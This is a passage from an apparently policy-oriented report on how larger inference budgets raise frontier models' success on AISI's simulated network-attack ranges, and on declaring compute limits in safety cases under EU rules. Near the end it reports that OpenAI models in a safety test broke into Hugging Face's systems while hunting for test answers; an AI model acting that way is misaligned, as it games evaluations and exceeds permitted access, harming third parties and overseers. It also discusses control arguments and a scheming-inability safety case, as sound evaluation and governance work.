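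Folkerts and colleagues tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% in relative terms. The gains did not plateau, and the person running the model needed no technical skill to obtain them. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the company network with 10 million tokens. A 59% increase would bring that to 15.6 steps, close to the 16 that AISI later reported for the model with a cap of 100 million.

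The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, which AISI now puts at 20 hours. On the control system, the newest models completed fewer than 1.5 of the seven steps on average.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, and its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI soon received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three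 of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable, but its success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement, which came from changing the model. Developers therefore can't assume that one version's success curve will hold for the next, even if the product's name stays the same.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would find it harder to get the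 same results.

Open-weight models can also carry out some of these attacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and finished it in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished it in six or seven of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, also found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

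An attacker could partly make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt really has a 10% chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results in hacking tests. Models lost track of what they had done, planned poorly over long periods and failed to recover from mistakes, so a longer attempt mostly cost more. In AISI's chart for The Last Ones, as described by The Decoder, GPT-4o's curve flattens early, while the newest models' curves climb steeply past 1 million tokens.

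Modest improvements in per-step accuracy can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if the model makes any mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the attack 19% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 72% of the time. If the model can also notice and repair its mistakes, many of them no longer end the attack and only use up tokens. A larger budget then helps because it gives the model more tokens for repairs.

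McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needs to do so.

Most of the improvement came from reach and reliability. On hacking tasks of average difficulty, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a task within its reach, and on FrontierMath the difference was about 63 points. Efficiency improved less consistently. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest on the hacking tasks, but the researchers found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

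Newer models also gain less from repeated attempts. Dividing a total budget fixed at the cap among ten separate attempts raised the average success rate on all five main benchmarks, but the gain shrank with each model generation. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The formula for repeated attempts may therefore underestimate what a new model can do with a very large budget.

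AISI expresses the effect as a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For the best current models on short hacking tasks, the estimated time horizon rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied only on tests at the smaller budget would underestimate both how capable the models are and how fast they are improving.

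The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it exceeds the longest task in the set, which takes an expert about 12 hours. In May, AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. The newest models sometimes don't need the larger budget. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A developer that relies on a newer model's better average could overlook a dangerous task that an older model does well.

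### Long tasks and the tokens they need

Tasks that take a skilled person longer also require more tokens from a model. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For each task, AISI used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens. The relationship held even for these attempts, which suggests that the longer tasks themselves require more tokens and that wasteful attempts don't fully explain it.

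AISI fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. If the exponent applies to human time, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Token use rises faster in AISI's own examples, in which an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. These examples are best read as very rough orders of magnitude, especially since individual tasks varied a lot and AISI has looked only at hacking and software.

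On that rough scale, the developer's test at 10 million tokens in the invented case would cover tasks that take a person a few hours. The security firm's budget of a billion tokens would extend that to tasks that take days or perhaps a week. In AISI's actual tests, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

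A fixed token budget therefore understates a model's ability on long tasks, because the model gets a full attempt at short tasks but is most likely to run out of tokens on the longest ones. The longest tasks are often the most important for safety, since a serious attack usually takes longer than a classroom exercise.

### Feedback on success

A model can use a large budget better if it gets feedback on whether its last answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a model submit more than one answer raised its success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to the final success rate.

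On TerminalBench, feedback seems mainly to have reduced the number of answers models had to submit. Models with feedback got 90% of the benefit of repeated submissions by their fifth answer, while those without it needed up to fourteen. A model working at a command line can already see much of what its commands do, so it needs less feedback on its answers.

Feedback on exam questions is artificial, because people working on unsolved problems have no answer key. The condition without feedback is therefore more realistic for a scientist with an open question. But hacking and programming tasks often provide feedback, so the condition with feedback is more realistic for many attacks.

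The success rates without feedback may still be too high, because the researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later changed its answer. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro the rates didn't fall, because models settled on the right answer and kept it. In a small pilot, another model could often pick out the best answer, so some of this loss is avoidable.

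AISI ran the hacking tests only with feedback, so its results can't show how much of the improvement depends on the feedback. An attacker who had to avoid detection, with few chances to try things on the target, might gain less from a large budget than these tests suggest.

### Which plateaus are real

To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

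g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log10(2)

Here y is the success rate in percentage points, and dividing by log10(2), about 0.3, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. They treated a slope below 1, which means that doubling the budget added less than about 0.3 percentage points, as a sign of diminishing returns.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. Results on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro were mixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

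The measure is sensitive to luck. Each model made 355 attempts at the short hacking tasks, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for its curve to count as rising. FrontierMath had twelve tasks, with 60 attempts per model in each condition, so one success in the second half is enough. A "still rising" label for one model is therefore weak evidence, but luck is a much less likely explanation when all ten models on one benchmark and all six on another have the label.

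Some of the flat curves reflect the test more than the model. On HealthBench, the cap was 10 million tokens, but almost no attempt came near it. Without feedback, every attempt ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, as did at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The flat line shows that these models stopped producing new answers in one continuous attempt with this scaffold, but it doesn't show what they could do if something made them use all 10 million tokens.

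Other ways of using the tokens did help on HealthBench. When the researchers divided the full budget among ten separate attempts, the share of conversations in which at least one attempt beat the midpoint score rose from 50% to 78%. A patient might not recognise the best of the ten answers. Still, a developer that saw only the flat curve might wrongly conclude that more compute can't help with medical questions.

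A curve can also flatten because the test has become too easy. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos Preview levelled off before 100 million tokens, although AISI had found that the earlier version was still improving at that point. The newer version was already completing most of the 32 steps, so it had little left to gain. Anthropic's older Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it. Measuring further gains in the newer Mythos Preview would require a harder test, whereas Sonnet 4.5 may have reached its limit.

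The evidence for plateaus is stronger outside hacking. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and most failed attempts ended in repetition before using all their tokens. AISI also notes that METR's software results suggest that gains may not continue at large budgets for all tasks. In hacking, Google DeepMind similarly found that Deep Think did not improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, although that mode uses compute differently from a long agent run.

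Recent models' hacking performance probably hasn't plateaued within the token budgets AISI has tried, except on tests they have nearly solved. That isn't evidence that performance would keep rising indefinitely with larger budgets. If each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points, going from 50 million to 100 million tokens takes ten times as many extra tokens as going from 5 million to 10 million for the same gain.

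The results also depend on how hard the testers tried. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and regard their results as a conservative lower limit on what extra compute can achieve. They didn't try teams of agents, or searches that drop weak lines of attack and put more compute into promising ones, though a security firm using a billion tokens would have good reason to try both.

### The falling price of a given ability

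An ability that takes a large budget today is likely to become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. It gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction.

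The price falls about 75-fold a year when an ability is new, and about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

Even so, in Brown's example the cost of an ability falls from $1 million to $100 in a year, which is faster than the measured trend. At 13-fold a year, that 10,000-fold drop would take about three and a half years. At the initial rate of 75-fold, the ability would still cost about $13,000 after one year. Developers therefore have more time than in Brown's example, but not much more if the ability becomes dangerous once it costs $13,000.

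The rate of cost decline differs between fields, at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on another. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the 13-fold average, uses five benchmarks, none of which measures hacking. If the average applied to hacking, an attack that cost $1,000 in tokens this year would cost about $77 next year.

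That $77 would usually buy the attack from a newer model, not from the same model at a lower price. A developer that tests its new release only at ordinary budgets might therefore still discover the danger in time, because the ability would appear in those tests once it became cheap. But a customer willing to spend $1,000 could use the current model for the attack before then, and only testing that model at a larger budget would reveal this risk.

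Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so inference budgets that look extreme now may become routine for ordinary companies, as million-token runs already have.

### Biology and other gaps

McFadyen and colleagues left out biology, one of the areas where developers worry most about misuse. Their medical benchmark is a poor substitute because answering patients' questions well has little in common with planning dangerous laboratory work.

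AISI's observation about feedback gives some reason to expect smaller gains there. A model can run a program thousands of times in an afternoon, but a cell culture takes days, and a failed experiment may not reveal what went wrong. Other parts of the work give quick feedback, such as checking a DNA sequence with software or searching the literature for a missing step, and extra tokens could plausibly help with both. A developer could test this by running such tasks at several budgets and scoring the computer-based steps separately from the laboratory steps.

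Evidence is also limited for very large budgets. Most of AISI's results stop at 50 or 100 million tokens, although AISI mentions that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. The billion tokens in the invented case are ten times AISI's usual maximum for long attacks, and the main example at that level, MirrorCode, is a programming task. Whether developers can predict results at untested budgets depends on the prediction method as much as on the models.

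The tests also provide little evidence about targets with active defenders. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier networks, but a model that spends a billion tokens attacking a real hospital would give the hospital's defenders many more chances to notice. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attacks by current models as noisy and fairly easy to detect. To measure how larger budgets affect detection, testers would need to run the same model at several budgets against a defended network and record how often the defenders caught it before it succeeded.

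## Whether a safety case should state a compute limit

A developer can't test a model at every inference budget its customers might use, so its judgement that the model is safe to release has to extend beyond its tests. A safety case sets out that judgement for others to check, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough under stated conditions. Those conditions could include a compute limit, the largest inference budget for which the developer claims the argument holds.

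Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers maintain a safety case until they decommission the system. A standard definition in the paper requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", so safety cases have never had to cover every possible use. For an AI model, the inference budget is a natural part of the operating environment, but developers have rarely included it.

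### How an inability argument works

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute, sets out an example safety case for hacking. It uses an inability argument, which is that a model could not cause a given harm even without safeguards. Developers can also make a control argument, that the safeguards would prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, that the model would reliably behave well even if it could cause harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar inability argument, with evidence that a model stays below a set of capability "red lines".

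The 2024 template starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable hacking risk. The developer breaks this claim down into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a data analyst or engineer with little security knowledge uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer must show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

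Nobody can test that on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are hacking exercises where the model has to find a hidden piece of text. The developer estimates how well an apprentice would do on them and sets a threshold accordingly. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model can't provide the uplift. This conclusion depends on several claims, including that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Goemans and colleagues list possible failures of the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters, next to the claims they would undermine.

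### Where the budget enters

None of the claims in the 2024 template specifies a number of tokens. The phrase "compute budget" appears only in the definitions, as an example of what makes a test setting realistic. Under the template, the testers' elicitation is adequate if it matches what the attacker could foreseeably achieve. Against the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and scaffolds until further effort brings diminishing returns. This was reasonable in 2024, when extra tokens rarely changed the results of hacking tests.

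In the invented case, the developer tested the model at 10 million tokens and found it below the threshold. That result is still true when the security firm uses a billion tokens, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the model cannot carry out the attack. The weak step is the inference from proxy tasks to real attacks, which is valid only if the test conditions represent real use.

An unstated compute budget also undermines the template's method of choosing what to test. Developers evaluate at least the "easiest" risk models, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in other scenarios. But the attackers in the easiest scenarios have at most $1,000, while the best-resourced states spend up to $1 billion on an operation. A model that fails with $1,000 of compute may succeed with $1 million. States already employ experts, so they gain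 less from the model than amateurs do, but a test on an amateur's budget is still weak evidence about what a state could do with it.

The template has two protections against this. Developers can set conservative thresholds, so that a modest improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous, and they must attach a protocol for revising the case when circumstances change. A margin of 10 points would not be enough if a hundredfold increase in compute adds 30 points. A larger compute budget might also not trigger the protocol, because the model stays the same.

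More recent safety cases have similar gaps. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe spending about four person-months reviewing a case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. They concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

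Barrett and colleagues also recommend stating in a safety case how long it is valid and what would invalidate it. They point out that a developer is usually working to improve some of the abilities it claims in the safety case that the model lacks. This also applies to inference compute, because developers build features that help a model make use of longer runs.

### What a developer would declare

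Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, argued in May 2026 that developers should state the conditions under which their safety claims apply, including the attacker's budget and strategy. An attacker can generate many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve an attack and put more compute into the versions that come closest to working. Cerruti considers fixed tests useful but insufficient for models that can search and reason for a long time, and wants testers to project the risk at different levels of effort.

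Combined with the reviewers' advice on validity, this suggests a procedure. The developer tests the model at several compute budgets, plots the success rate against budget, and projects the curve to larger budgets with a stated uncertainty. It then declares a limit, separating the range it tested from the range it only projected, and tests again before allowing use beyond that limit. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to state when their justification for a model's safety would stop holding.

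The declaration would also have to describe how the testers used the tokens, which developers often leave out. Of the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 57 gave no cost limit and 34 didn't state how many independent attempts the testers made. The developer should also report why failed attempts ended, because a larger token budget is much more likely to help an attempt that ran out of tokens than one that failed for another reason. On TerminalBench without feedback, about a third of attempts ended because the tokens ran out, compared with none on HealthBench.

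Regulators could add technical annexes to the EU's Code of Practice covering Caparelli Piochi's budget declarations and tests at the largest deployed budget. An auditor could then check the declared budget against signed technical specifications and logs. In high-risk applications, developers would also log the model's full reasoning and let auditors see it on request.

Testing at the largest deployed budget is stricter than a projection because the developer has to run the test at the limit it declares. The developer can either pay for a larger test or offer customers a smaller budget. But a per-call declaration is too narrow for agents. The paper's example is a hacking agent that passes at its standard budget but becomes dangerous when it can search the web, run code and try attacks repeatedly. A declaration would have to cover the whole task to account for such an agent.

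Caparelli Piochi acknowledges other limits. Budget declarations work only where the provider controls the infrastructure, and open-weight developers would instead disclose budgets in a model card. The rules don't cover distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model may acquire an ability that the larger one needed a lot of inference compute to show, and then use it with little compute. Logs are also useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

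Safety cases for self-driving cars, which influenced the 2024 template, offer a useful comparison. A manufacturer specifies a car's "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The domain might be certain city streets, below a certain speed, without snow. If snow starts to fall, a fully driverless car should detect it and stop somewhere safe. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove that the car can drive in a blizzard, as long as it makes sure that the car won't drive in one.

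A compute limit would similarly let a developer make a modest claim that it can support, but the limit would probably be harder to enforce. The car has sensors that detect snow, whereas there may be no single company that sees all the tokens used for one task. Passengers also have no reason to want the car to leave its domain, while an attacker may want to exceed a compute limit because the model becomes more capable beyond it.

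### A worked projection

Suppose a model succeeds at 20% of a developer's hacking tasks with 10 million tokens, and the developer's capability threshold is 50%. Suppose also that success rises by g percentage points with each tenfold increase in the budget. The projected success rate at t tokens is

S(t) = 20 + g × log10(t / 10 million)

and it reaches 50% at

t = 10 million × 10^(30/g)

The table shows the result for three slopes. The costs are based on $1 per million tokens, and the last column is calculated as if the price of a given ability falls about 13-fold a year, the recent average.

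| Gain per tenfold increase | Budget at which success reaches 50% | Cost now | Cost after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 316 million tokens | $316 | $24 |
| 15 points | 1 billion tokens | $1,000 | $77 |
| 10 points | 10 billion tokens | $10,000 | $769 |

A modest change in the slope has a large effect on the limit, because the slope is in the exponent. The developer's best estimate of the slope might be 15 points, but if 20 is plausible, the developer should declare a limit of no more than about 300 million tokens. The security firm's billion tokens would then be well outside the safety case.

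Measuring the slope accurately takes many attempts. Suppose the developer makes 100 attempts at 1 million tokens and 100 at 10 million, and finds success rates of 5% and 20%. The true gain from the tenfold increase could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The projected limit then falls between about 180 million and a trillion tokens, even if the 20% figure is exactly right. With 1,000 attempts at each budget, the range narrows to between about 460 million and 3.2 billion tokens.

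The 1,000 attempts at 10 million tokens would cost up to $10,000. The same money would pay for 100 attempts at 100 million tokens, which would measure the success rate less precisely but show whether the line stays straight. The larger runs are probably better in most cases, because a precise slope doesn't help if the line bends.

The projection also assumes that users put all the tokens into one run. If every task had the same 20% chance of success at 10 million tokens, four independent attempts would succeed 59% of the time and use only 40 million tokens, far below any limit in the table. If the model always solved a fifth of the tasks and never solved the rest, repeated attempts would add nothing. The developer has to check the results task by task to see which case is closer to the truth, and should base the limit on whichever way of using the tokens works best.

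### How well such forecasts have worked

Researchers have checked forecasts for repeated attempts more thoroughly than for long runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from small samples with results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The most common method, which fits a power law to the success rate, often predicted poorly, partly because the early part of a curve may not follow the same law as the later part. A rising power law also has no ceiling, so it can predict success rates above 100%. Another existing method tended to underestimate success rates, which is more dangerous in a safety case than overestimating them.

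Their own method estimates how success rates vary across problems, then applies the formula for repeated attempts to the whole distribution. The researchers also sampled the hardest problems more heavily. Problems that the model solves 25% or 75% of the time are both almost certain to be solved after many attempts, so the forecast depends mainly on problems with success rates close to zero. The new method did at least as well as the older ones for every model and sample size tested.

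In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how often Claude models would give dangerous chemical or biological information. They estimated the chance that each prompt would produce such an answer, then extrapolated from how quickly those chances rose among the ten most effective prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

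An estimate within a factor of ten helps in deciding whether to worry, but that margin is wide for a limit. Both studies also assume that attackers don't learn from earlier attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods such as repairing code after seeing it fail, which an agent does for much of a long run. Their forecasts would therefore not apply to a single run of a billion tokens.

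Forecasts based on training compute are a loose analogy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that they were reliable when the largest model used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, and unreliable when the gap was larger. Going from 10 million tokens to a billion is also a hundredfold increase. Testers could check whether inference forecasts are reliable over the same range by fitting AISI's existing success curves up to 1 million tokens and comparing the projections with the results at 100 million.

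### Curves that bend

Performance can stop improving with little warning as inference compute increases. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort rose through the first four settings, but it did not improve further at the fifth and highest. A projection from the lower settings would have overestimated its accuracy at the highest one.

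More compute can even make results worse. One common method has a model write many answers and uses a scoring system to choose the best. The more answers the model writes, the more likely it is that one gets a high score without being good. In a simulation in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), eight answers gave the best results, and larger budgets did worse. In a test on school mathematics problems, a small model did best with a single answer. These results are less reassuring for hacking, because the attacker can often see directly whether an attempt worked.

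For safety, the more serious error is to miss a curve that bends upwards. Even the simple formula for repeated attempts can produce such a curve. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, ten attempts succeed 1% of the time and a hundred succeed 9.5% of the time. With the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale, a straight line through those results predicts 18% for a thousand attempts, but the formula gives 63%. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the newest models' curves also became much steeper after 1 million tokens.

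There may be no curve to project if the model never succeeds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's harm rate is p or half of p. For a clean result to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of ten, the number of independent trials has to be about

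n = 4.6 / p

This is 460 trials if p is 1%, but 460,000 if p is one in 100,000, which is the chance of success per attempt in the earlier example of an attacker who spends $10 million on $100 attempts. Running 460,000 trials at $100 each would cost $46 million. Kaur concludes that tests of a practical size can support claims about common harms but not about very rare ones.

A few large runs may be more informative than many small ones. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how differently safe and dangerous models would do on the test. If a procedure succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failure of the procedure is as informative as about 4,400 prompts in a test for a harm rate of 0.1%. A run with a very large compute budget could be such a procedure if a dangerous model would usually succeed with that much compute. Developers therefore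 have a reason to test near the declared limit, even if they can make only a few attempts there.

### New scaffolds and unexpected behaviour

A success curve depends on both the model and its scaffold. In late 2023, Microsoft used a better prompting method to narrowly beat the score of Google's new Gemini Ultra on a broad knowledge test, days after Google announced it. *We need a science of evals* gives this as an example of how hard it is to make confident claims about a model's maximum capabilities. Since then, changing two OpenAI settings nearly tripled a score on ARC-AGI-3 and cut the output tokens to a sixth. A compute limit based on the old settings would have been far too high, because users could get the better result with fewer tokens.

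Some improvements may use compute that a token limit doesn't count. According to Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk*, an attacker with about $36 of computing time could improve a hacking agent's success rate on one test by more than 40%. If the attacker spends that money before the attack, the number of tokens used during the attack may not rise. The safety case should therefore name the scaffolds and modifications it covers.

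Long runs can also produce behaviour that the testers weren't measuring. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test and had spent a lot of inference compute getting internet access. Testers could not have predicted the break-in by projecting the models' scores on the test, because the scores only measure how many tasks the models solve.

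The incident also shows that large tests carry risks. Retesting at ten times the previous compute budget gives the model more opportunity to escape the test environment, so the developer may need stronger containment first. Setting that up takes time, and some testers told Axios they were already getting far less time before releases. A duty to retest before raising a limit would be easier to meet than a duty to finish every large test before release, because the developer could release the model with a low limit and raise it later.

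### Keeping users below the limit

A compute limit changes the kind of argument the developer is making. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes capability-based claims from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. "The model can't do this" is a capability-based claim, but "the model can't do this with fewer than 300 million tokens" is useful only if something keeps users below that limit or if nobody dangerous can afford more. In the terms of the 2024 template, the developer then needs a control argument as well as an inability argument.

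A developer that serves its own model could cap the inference compute each account uses, but an attacker can open several accounts and divide the work among them, much as a customer could divide it among hosts. If the developer expected an attacker to control up to ten accounts, it could set each account's cap at a tenth of the limit in the safety case.

With a limit of 300 million tokens, that would be 30 million per account. Some ordinary businesses use that much in 15 minutes, so the developer couldn't apply such a cap to all traffic. It could instead cap only requests that look like hacking, and raise the cap for security firms whose identity and purpose it has checked. Attackers would then have to disguise their requests as well as divide them. Hosts' monitoring could help catch those who do this badly, but a careful attacker might still get through.

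Nobody can enforce a limit on an open-weight model that runs on the user's own chips. An honest company could still use the model-card disclosure that Caparelli Piochi proposes to tell when it needed to run its own tests, but the disclosure would not restrain an attacker. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest in the 2024 template that an open model's safety case may need more foresight. It has to allow for later scaffolds and cheaper computing, without relying on the developer to lower the limit if that limit proves wrong.

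### Starting from the attacker's budget

The developer could instead start with what a plausible attacker would spend and show that the model stays below the threshold at that budget. The 2024 template already contains the necessary figures, but it uses them to describe attackers, not to set a number of tokens. The table converts these figures to tokens at $1 per million and applies the middle slope from the worked projection, 15 points per tenfold increase.

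| Attacker | Budget for one operation | Tokens it could buy | Projected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and individual professionals | Up to $1,000 | Up to 1 billion | Up to 50% |
| Moderately resourced states and commercial hacking firms | Up to $1–10 million | Up to 1–10 trillion | 95% or more |
| Well-resourced states | $10 million to $1 billion | 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion | More than 100% |

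An amateur who spent the whole $1,000 on tokens would just reach the threshold. The figures for well-resourced states are impossible, so the straight line can't extend that far. A developer could claim to have considered an attacker with $10 million only if it had run much larger tests or had a separate reason to expect a plateau.

A limit based on the attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer found convenient to test. It also accounts for attackers who split their use across accounts, because the budget covers everything they spend. The safety case should give the budget in dollars and update the number of tokens as prices fall. If the price of running the model halved, an attacker with $1,000 could buy 2 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, and a test that had been large enough would now be too small.

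Deciding how much spending is plausible is difficult. Cerruti argues that a large expected payoff can make heavy spending rational. In the worked example, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens costs another $9,000 and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. That is worth paying if a successful attack would earn more than $60,000, so an individual criminal attacking a large company might well exceed the template's $1,000. A developer also has a commercial reason to assume that attackers are poor. Government security agencies know more about real attackers' spending and don't profit from the model's release, so they would be better placed to set the figure.

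A developer should use both the attacker's budget and the compute limit. The budget determines how much compute the safety case needs to cover, and the limit shows how much the evidence covers. If the evidence stops at 300 million tokens and a plausible attacker can buy a billion, the developer has to run larger tests or show that its safeguards would stop the attacker between those two amounts. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so its developer can rely only on the larger tests, and should withhold the model if it can't run them or if the model fails.

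## What regulation now requires of developers, deployers and hosts

Under EU rules, developers of the most advanced models should consider inference compute when they test, but the rules set no minimum budget. A customer who raises the budget has much lighter obligations, and the company that supplies the chips has almost none. In the United States, California and New York have laws on frontier models, but both laws largely let the developer decide whether extra inference compute requires a new report.

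The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers (which it calls providers) of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't specify how much inference compute an evaluation should use.

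### How the Code of Practice treats inference compute

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains fuller instructions. One of its opening principles is that developers should take account of "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The developer in the invented case sells enough access for a user to spend a billion tokens on one target, so it could hardly call that use unforeseeable.

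Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life at trigger points they choose. The Code lists inference compute as one possible basis for a trigger. A developer could, for example, rerun a short set of hacking tasks whenever its customers' largest runs pass ten times the inference compute used in testing. A worrying result should lead to a broader assessment. But a developer could instead base its triggers on time or training compute and ignore inference compute, provided it justifies the choice in its safety framework.

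Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation in the full assessment before release. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and the first example listed is adapting test-time compute. They must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in their own risk scenarios and the way they expect customers to use the model. A government institute now runs hacking tests at 100 million tokens, so a regulator could reasonably argue that 10 million is no longer state of the art.

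The Code doesn't state how much a misuser can spend. For a different purpose, protecting a model's parameters from theft, it describes an attacker equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a developer assumed the same attacker in its hacking tests, and 1% of the money went on tokens at about $1 per million, the attacker could buy roughly 10 billion tokens, a thousand times the evaluated budget in the invented case.

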